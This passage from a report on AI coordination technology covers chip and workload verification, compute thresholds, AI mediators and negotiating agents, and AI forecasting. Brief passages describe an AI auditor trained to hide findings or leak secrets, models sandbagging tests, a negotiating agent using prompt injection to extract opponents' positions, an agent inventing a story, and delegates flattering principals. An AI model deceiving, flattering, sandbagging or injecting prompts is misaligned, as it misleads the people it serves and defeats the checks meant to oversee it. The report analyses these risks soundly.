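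Inspectors also need to keep their tests private. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

Harack thinks the method in the demonstration could be applied at scale today, and that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to keep out the United States or China, and Harack suggests it would be foolhardy to assume that neither could break in. Treaty monitoring would need stronger protection, perhaps from the commitments and neutral data centre in the scheme above.

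An AI auditor is also harder to trust than ordinary software, because nobody can read a language model's weights, as they could a program's code, and be sure what it will do. The model's supplier might have trained it to overlook something or to pass on secrets. Restricting the auditor to agreed answers limits leaks, since ten yes-or-no answers can carry at most ten bits of information, but it doesn't make the answers correct. Harack and colleagues recommend open work on meta-evaluations, which are ways of demonstrating that secret test code does what its owner claims. They expect these to make rigged tests much harder to create, though never impossible.

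### What works now

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 survey by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart divides methods of tracking AI chips into low-tech and high-tech. Low-tech methods depend on physical access to data centres, where inspectors count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. These visits resemble the inspections under the START nuclear treaties, and MIRI thinks countries could begin them almost immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also need little new technology.

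These methods are better at showing that a data centre is idle than at showing what a busy one is doing. David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, infers in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart, which could make a treaty much cheaper and so easier to agree on.

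High-tech tracking would have chips confirm their location by replying to signals from several servers, which time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else, so chips need better tamper-proofing first.

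Inspectors could also monitor signals that chips can't easily hide, such as power use. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used a sensor outside the chip to record the current that a GPU drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so it could flag unfamiliar activity without examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When prohibited training alternated with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

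The monitor also raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. An alarm would therefore have to lead to a closer look, perhaps re-running the suspicious job, rather than end the deal as detection does in the game.

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about what could follow. They find that many AI agreements can be verified without speculative technological advances, and that checks on AI development and use in data centres could work within a few years of serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments are unlikely to accept close inspection.

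| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

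Harack and colleagues are optimistic even though they assume difficult conditions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. They also suppose that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

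The report's time estimates depend on where the verification equipment goes. New mechanisms inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them, produce the chips and replace a meaningful share of those already in use. Each side would also find it extremely difficult to prove that the chips had no covert functions. Equipment outside the chip, such as a device on a network cable, can use older and simpler components that both sides can inspect. The report suggests this equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy.

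That figure refers only to narrow devices. The same report says the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network scheme at scale are largely unknown. It also warns that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to install the equipment. No government has yet built such a system, so these estimates are informed but untested.

Engineers have started to build some of the parts. Amodo is making a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running an adversarial testbed on servers with Nvidia H100 chips inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the mechanisms, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo describes both projects as under way but reports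 no results from either, so it is too early to say whether the equipment can withstand someone determined to cheat.

The field is growing but small. A verification workshop in May brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

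| Method | What it can check | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and satellites | Sites and numbers of chips | Works now, given access |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects | Works now, but unreliable alone |
| Confidential computing for commercial secrets | Agreed tests on private data | Works now |
| Network taps and re-running samples | Whether chips did the declared jobs | In pilot at Amodo |
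| Power monitoring | Whether a chip is training a model | Worked in Kimpson's experiment; not yet in use |
| Timed signals to locate chips | Approximate location | Design; needs better tamper-proofing |
| Audited reports of computing use | Share spent on AI research | Design |
| Neutral data centre for state secrets | Compliance without disclosure | Design |
| New monitoring inside AI chips | What each chip computes | Design; several years away |
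| AI auditor for rival states | Questions that need judgement | Design |

### Fabricated evidence

Confidential monitoring protects the inspected party's secrets but makes some kinds of cheating easier. An AI auditor can examine only what the inspected party gives it. That party could remove incriminating files or have another AI system fabricate years of convincing laboratory notes. Human inspectors might notice signs the auditor would miss, such as an empty laboratory or a nervous technician.

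Commitments solve part of this problem. If equipment at the network taps recorded a job when it ran, the operator can't claim later that it ran a different job. But a commitment shows only that data has not changed since it was recorded, so it can't show that laboratory notes were true when somebody typed them.

Kimpson's power monitor has a similar weakness. It learns what permitted work looks like from a recording of the operator supposedly doing it. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An incomplete recording is easier to spot. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Inspectors could supervise the recording or make it on hardware they control, but they would need more access.

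A developer could also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. MIRI suggests requiring proof that the weights under test match those in training or deployment. This would catch a substitute, but not a model that deliberately performs badly on the test.

Using several kinds of evidence makes fabrication harder, because false records would have to match power use, network traffic and what employees tell inspectors. An AI auditor is therefore more convincing as an addition to physical inspection than as a replacement for it.

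### Hidden facilities

A cheat that can build a secret site might not bother to evade the equipment at a declared one. According to Lifland, auditors must confirm both that the chips they can see are doing the declared work and that there are no other chips. If they fail at either, nearly any agreement to slow AI development fails, even one that only requires safety measures, because a company could switch those measures off on hidden chips.

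Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cheat faces a 95% chance of detection at a declared data centre and a 20% chance at a hidden one. It will choose the hidden one, so the agreement depends on the 20% chance, which is below the one-third threshold in the basic game. Raising detection at the declared site to 99% would not help. This is a good reason not to judge verification by its most sophisticated tool alone.

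Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can detect the buildings, and intelligence agencies can look for unusual power supplies, although some states are much better at this than others. MIRI recommends tracking chips more than buildings because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. If inspectors know how many chips left the factory and how many are at declared sites, they can look for any that are missing. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to account for.

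Smaller sites make verification harder. Monitoring only large data centres would encourage cheats to spread training across many small ones, and Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement might have to monitor consumer chips too, or have manufacturers limit what they can do. Whistleblowers would matter more if training were spread out this way, because secret projects still need staff.

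### Rules tied to training compute

Many proposals for regulating AI use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a stand-in for the model's capability. Training compute is relatively easy to measure because it depends on physical chips. MIRI calls it a useful but imperfect stand-in, and recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that it is becoming a worse one.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have misjudged which models exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

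The figure matters because regulators have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as a starting point when the company backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish now warns that the threshold alone would miss some capable models, and says relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, a tenth of the old figure.

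Lowering the compute threshold only delays the problem. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (a rate invented for illustration), they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years. Inspectors would also have many more training runs to check, because smaller runs are cheaper, and those runs would be easier to hide.

backslashN (2026) wrote on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the disclosure was really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. One of these, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that its strongest ones may well have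 used more compute. The conclusion is therefore less certain for the most dangerous models, though it still applies to capable ones just behind them.

Verification tools that check the content of a computation are weakened less than rules that count operations. Harack and colleagues had already assumed rapid algorithmic progress and training at small sites, and re-running a job works the same way at any size. Lifland's proposal may even look better after the disclosure. Audited reports limit nothing by themselves, but they would make it possible to check a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, the restriction Lifland most favours. Such a cap should slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the training of new models. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

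Limits could also be based on a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each developer would commit not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, because reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, can add a lot of capability without changing the loss.

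Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated the three models as almost identical. It could also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may create its own safety problems.

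Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal work. This approach would track the danger more closely than a compute limit, but rivals would find it harder to verify because it requires deeper access and reliable tests. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

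## Negotiation and mediation tools

Negotiation tools are meant to help people reach agreements, which verification tools can then check. AI agents can already haggle over second-hand goods, and an AI mediator has written statements that divided groups preferred to a human's. Bargaining between rival governments is much harder than the tasks tested so far.

### Delegates and a neutral mediator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* sets out a design with two kinds of AI system. A delegate works for one party, its principal. A mediator works for neither side and carries proposals between the delegates. If two AI developers wanted to agree on a slower pace, the negotiation might go like this:

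1. Each delegate reads its developer's documents and asks about whatever it is least sure of, such as whether the company would rather lose three months of training or admit inspectors.
2. The delegate plans a strategy. It returns to its principal when an important question comes up that it can't answer with confidence.
3. Each side tells the mediator things it would hide from the other, such as the longest delay it could accept. The mediator uses this information but doesn't pass it on.
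4. The mediator searches for deals that both sides would think well of and proposes them to the delegates.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal back to its principal and explains the trade-offs and why getting more would be difficult. The principals approve it, reject it or ask for changes.

Software should help most with searching for possible agreements. Ten issues with four options each make more than a million possible packages, far more than human negotiators could discuss. In many of the best packages, each side gives up one issue in exchange for another. Suppose getting its way on the start date is worth 8 points to the first developer and 3 to the second, while getting its way on inspections is worth 2 to the first and 7 to the second. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each developer gets 5 points. If the first decides the start date and the second decides the inspections,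 they get 8 and 7.

A third party that both sides trust could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system whose code both sides can inspect. It also sketches an AI arbitrator to settle later disputes about what a deal requires, because the prospect of an expensive dispute can deter people from signing. A company could ask a court to enforce the arbitrator's ruling, but a government usually could not.

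Forethought's simpler version, fast facilitation, is for groups of about 3 to 300 people who want to reach a joint decision. The AI system briefly interviews everyone in private, without using delegates. It maps where they agree and disagree, and works out whose views are most likely to change that map. It then circulates a summary and proposes a statement or next step, which it revises until enough people can accept it. A group of allied governments might use such a system to settle a common position before bargaining with a rival.

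Forethought considers fast facilitation fairly feasible with current technology. Participants could still cheat by lying or by hiding instructions to the AI in their answers (prompt injection). Forethought thinks keeping the process open, so that others can look for cheating, may be enough. Openness would be harder in the full design, where the mediator's main advantage is that it keeps secrets.

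### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Even a perfectly secure and impartial mediator would miss some good deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them but has only a general idea of what it is worth to the other. Either can walk away, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. If it is uncertain which of them values the item more, no set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

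Honesty costs each side money. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost can each be anything from 0 to 1, with every figure equally likely. A naive mediator asks for both figures, approves the trade if the reported value is higher than the reported cost, and sets the price halfway between them. A buyer with a value of 0.9 who faces an honest seller does best by claiming 0.6. The buyer loses every trade in which the seller's cost is between 0.6 and 0.9, but gains more from the better price on the other trades. The seller has the same reason to overstate the cost.

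A better mediator gives both sides a reason to be honest by refusing deals with small gains. In this standard case, the best feasible scheme approves a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25, and sets the price at 1/6 plus a third of their sum. If the value is 0.9 and the cost is 0.5, they trade at about 0.63. If the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.6, the mediator reports no deal, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have benefited both.

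The loss is easy to calculate. Let *x* be the value minus the cost. When both figures are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a positive gap of size *x* has density 1 − *x*. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, would be

∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6.

The best feasible scheme captures only the part where *x* is at least a quarter:

∫¼¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64.

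That is about 84% of the possible gain. The scheme loses seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones.

AI mediators could still help a lot despite this result, because human negotiators also lose deals through fatigue, anger and failure to think of a good package. But making the mediator more intelligent would not remove the limit. The mediator must also stick to its refusals, because if both sides expect to keep talking after it reports no deal, they again have a reason to lie to it.

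Relaxing the theorem's assumptions would help more than a cleverer mediator:

- **Private information.** If verification tools could prove both figures, the mediator could approve every worthwhile trade. In principle, proving one side's figure would be enough, but that side would then get none of the gain. This helps to explain why a developer might refuse to reveal how much a delay would really cost it.
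- **Freedom to walk away.** If both sides bind themselves to a procedure before they learn their own figures, economists know of rules that achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. AI developers might therefore find it easier to agree on a procedure before they know who will be ahead.
- **No outside money.** A sponsor could charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. Neither would then gain by lying. In the standard case this would cost the sponsor 1/6 on average, as much as all the trades are worth.

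The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides already know that a deal must be worthwhile. If the buyer's value is certainly above 0.6 and the seller's cost is certainly below 0.4, both sides always gain by trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Two developers could be in this position if they shared strong evidence that a race would end in disaster.

### The Habermas Machine and its successors

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with an AI mediator. A Google DeepMind team built the mediator, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of about five.

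Each participant wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the leading statements to the group. Participants ranked them and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The human mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In separate groups, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first attempt in about two-thirds of final choices. Participants' views also moved closer together after AI mediation, but not when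 people only read each other's opinions.

A 56% preference is a modest win over briefly trained amateurs who could not revise their statements. More importantly, participants gave nothing up by endorsing a statement. They had no secret limit to protect and little to gain from lying, so the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified did not arise.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up, attributes most of the machine's success to the simulated election. Because the election counts rankings instead of how strongly people felt, participants also have less reason to exaggerate. After receiving the critiques, however, the machine tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers warranted. Some people may welcome that in a citizens' assembly, but a government in the majority would probably object.

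*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection to the aim of consensus from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that certain groups can be significantly less willing to accept AI mediation.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, a public website of the same name that gives each user an AI agent as a delegate. The agent interviews the user, remembers their views and joins discussions while they are away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

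The agents may not have represented their users very well. Opinions the agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity scale). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, so the underlying models may have supplied much of the content. Users rarely noticed or minded enough to step in. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one.

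Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between how concrete a statement is and how well it represents the group. Two AI judges rated the concreteness of the winning statements from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Habermolt's statements averaged 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges found its statements less representative of the group, although they disagreed about how much. This trade-off matters for treaties because a vague promise, such as one to develop AI responsibly, is easy to endorse but impossible for inspectors to verify.

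People have also used AI-supported discussion during real conflicts. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* cites Allan Cheboi of Build Up, who reported that more than 6,500 citizens had contributed to Sudan's Tagadom process through online platforms with AI features, including pol.is. This shows that the platforms can gather views from many people during a conflict, including people abroad, but not that they can get armed groups to accept a deal.

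### How well AI agents bargain

The closest real-world equivalent to Forethought's delegates was an office market that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had a $100 budget and an interview of less than ten minutes, in which the agent learned what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

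Participants rated the deals as fair, with scores near the midpoint between unfair to one side and unfair to the other. Nearly half said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one they already owned, and another invented a story about moving house. The agents could not check with their principals, and there was no mediator, so the trial left out two of the main safeguards in Forethought's design. The participants also worked for the company that made the agents. In parallel runs, stronger models got better prices, which is relevant to the problem of uneven access.

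Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested bargaining styles in a much larger tournament, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but claimed less value in each one. Dominant agents claimed more value when they did reach a deal. The best all-round agent, which reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, prepared thoroughly, reasoned step by step and kept its plans from the other side.

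The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents rated it in the bottom 4% of all agents for how satisfying the negotiation was, and this kept it from winning the overall prize. A government negotiating once over something vital might willingly accept that rating. A mediator would be an even better target for prompt injection, because it would hold both sides' secrets.

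Language models don't always negotiate better than older kinds of software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggled over prices. Nine language models lost significantly to the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and one did badly mainly because its answers exceeded a 90-second limit on the researchers' computer. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

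The study also supports a more general warning about testing, that a good score in one kind of negotiation is weak evidence of performance in another. One program had learned to bargain in isolated one-to-one negotiations. When it had to compete for scarce shippers, the share of negotiations in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. In a long-running competition for negotiating software, which de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also describe, a simple strategy that learned nothing about its opponent outperformed the strongest entries from four different years by exploiting regularities in the test problems.

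### From small deals to states

An AI agent that misjudges the price of a bicycle loses its owner a few dollars, but a bad arms agreement could leave a country exposed for years. A government is also harder to represent than a person trading a bicycle, who knows roughly what they want, because its ministries may disagree about what it wants. And a promise to limit AI development has to be kept long after the negotiations end, unlike a sale, which is completed in one exchange.

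AI systems have done poorly on the tests closest to diplomacy, which assess the advice they give. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, asked six leading chatbots about real situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. In the first round, *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten dimensions. They found that the chatbots skipped basic checks any human mediator would make, and the average score was 26.7 out of 100. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (IFIT, 2026) reports that the average rose to 37.1 a year later. ChatGPT scored highest with 47, just below the pass mark of 50.

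These scores probably understate what a purpose-built tool could do. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that small changes to the instructions reduced the models' main weaknesses. But mediation is much harder than giving good advice, because both sides would be trying to mislead the system.

Some negotiators already use AI to help their own side. In November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said he used it to analyse draft peace agreements with Ukraine and to ask how a deal could better reflect Russia's position (24 Канал, *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди*, 2026). Advancing their side's position is part of a delegate's job, but if each side only gets better arguments for its own position and nobody builds a trusted mediator, the sides may come no closer to agreement.

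Forethought identifies security as a major obstacle and says the kind needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. If the seller's cost of 0.5 leaked in the earlier example, the buyer could offer 0.51 and keep almost all the gain. Harack's doubt that confidential computing could keep out the United States or China applies at least as strongly to a machine holding both governments' final offers.

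Delegates might also flatter their principals. Forethought considers how to make an AI system serve someone's real interests, instead of telling them what they like to hear, an unsolved problem. A minister whose delegate tells them their country's position is strong may hold out for too much, which is one of the causes of failed bargaining in Fearon's model. The principal's final approval is a safeguard only if the principal examines the proposal critically, and Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents. Negotiations between states are also too rare for a delegate's record to expose the problem quickly.

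Each side would need proof that the AI mediator was neutral. Engineers could run the same case twice with the countries' names swapped and see whether the proposals changed. That would reveal a crude bias, but not one that appeared only in situations the tests had missed. As with an AI auditor, inspecting the model's weights would not rule out such a hidden bias. Each government would also have reason to distrust a model from a company in the other's country.

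Human mediators want more limited tools for now. *AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper recommends that AI support human mediators with tasks such as translation, sorting information and exploring scenarios, starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario simulator. A simulator could be useful without holding either side's secrets or having to prove its neutrality to both. Forethought likewise sees low-stakes negotiations as a training ground for the full system, though it expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business.

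## Tools for shared knowledge and forecasting

A deal to slow down AI development will appeal to a government that thinks advanced AI could cause a disaster, but will look like a loss to one that thinks AI is nearly harmless. Tools for shared knowledge and forecasting could bring their views closer by helping both judge the risk accurately. AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and AI writes much of the fact-checking on the social network X. But it is less clear why one government should trust a model built in another country.

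### Agreeing on a danger

The cheating game used earlier for verification shows why a shared estimate of risk matters. Each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 4 if it races alone. This version adds two more invented numbers. A developer that holds back alone gets 0, and both developers believe that any race has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing alone is worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 each gets when both hold back, so neither developer wants to break a joint promise, even if nobody could detect it.

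Both developers have to believe the forecast. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% still values racing alone at 3.6, so it will race. It stops being tempted to race alone only when its estimate rises above 25%.

Even if both developers believe the forecast, they may still race. Holding back is worth 3 if the other developer also holds back and 0 if the other races, while racing is worth 2.4 and 0.6 in the same two cases. If *q* is the chance that the other holds back, then holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is more than one half. If both developers have read the forecast privately, but neither knows whether the other has, each may race out of caution.

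The two sides lack common knowledge of the forecast. To have it, each must know the forecast, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this too, and so on. Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge, because the sender can't be sure that a message arrived and the recipient can't be sure that the confirmation did. Publishing the forecast in front of both sides works much better. Schulman valued the AI employees' statement for a similar reason.

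In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors. Very few powerful people want a takeover, but he thinks many underestimate the risk. He would more than halve his own estimate of the risk if he expected people to hold reasonable beliefs about it.

### How good AI forecasters are

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that guides it through a research routine. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning to produce a final probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates that a good routine improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress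 in the underlying models.

The best-known test comparing AI forecasters with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61.

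In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences between old and new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed record of past human performance.

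*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and gives forecasters the current market price. By August, no human or AI entrant had reliably outperformed that price, so copying it would have been hard to beat.

Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the best AI systems against a team of professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

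| Season | AI team's score | Statistically clear winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Professionals |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Professionals |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Professionals |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Professional forecasters still took the top four individual places in the summer. But an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On ordinary questions, the best people and the best AI systems now perform too similarly to tell which are better.

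Treaty negotiators would need answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if both sides slow down. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year ago. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

A conditional forecast can also mislead. Governments might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident. A correct forecast could then show more danger in the futures with a treaty than in those without one, even if the treaty itself reduced the danger. Negotiators need to know what effect the treaty would have. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game to test the ability to predict such effects, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

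Forecasters are particularly weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by November. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that an earlier group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue growth.

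Past accuracy may not settle disputes about long-term danger either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed equally well overall on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. This record gives no reason to prefer either group's view where they disagree about the long term.

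### Forethought's tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) imagines three tools that would give people a more accurate view of their situation:

- **Ambient superforecasting** would let anyone type in a question about the future, as in a web search, and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's.
- **Scenario planning on tap** would show the likely consequences of different decisions.
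- **Automated OSINT**, short for open-source intelligence, would provide professional-quality analysis of public information.

Ambient superforecasting nearly exists already. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking a FutureSearch system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A team of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

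Scenario planning depends on conditional forecasts, which are harder for AI systems, but it may be more useful than a single probability. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers can do little with a probability alone, because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI could answer such follow-up questions far more cheaply than a panel of people.

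Automated intelligence analysis could support verification directly, for example by searching public records for signs of an undeclared data centre. AI can already do some of the reading this requires. For one forecasting question, Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results in documents that Ethiopia's election board had published. But a state trying to hide a data centre would publish much less and might plant false records.

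### Community Notes and AI fact-checking

Contributors to Community Notes, the correction system on X, write notes and rate them, and a public algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that it favours notes rated helpful by people who have usually disagreed in the past. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

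The algorithm estimates these quantities from the pattern of ratings. Raters don't report their politics, but the viewpoints it finds closely match political ideology. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness passes a threshold, not counting approval that the note's slant can explain.

Suppose 70% of raters lean right, with a viewpoint of +1, and 30% lean left, with a viewpoint of −1. Note A appeals to 90% of the right-leaning raters and 10% of the left-leaning ones. Note B appeals to 60% of each group. In a simple vote, A wins by 66% to 60%. If we ignore the baseline and generosity terms, the algorithm gives A a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. B gets a helpfulness of 0.6 and no slant, so B ranks higher.

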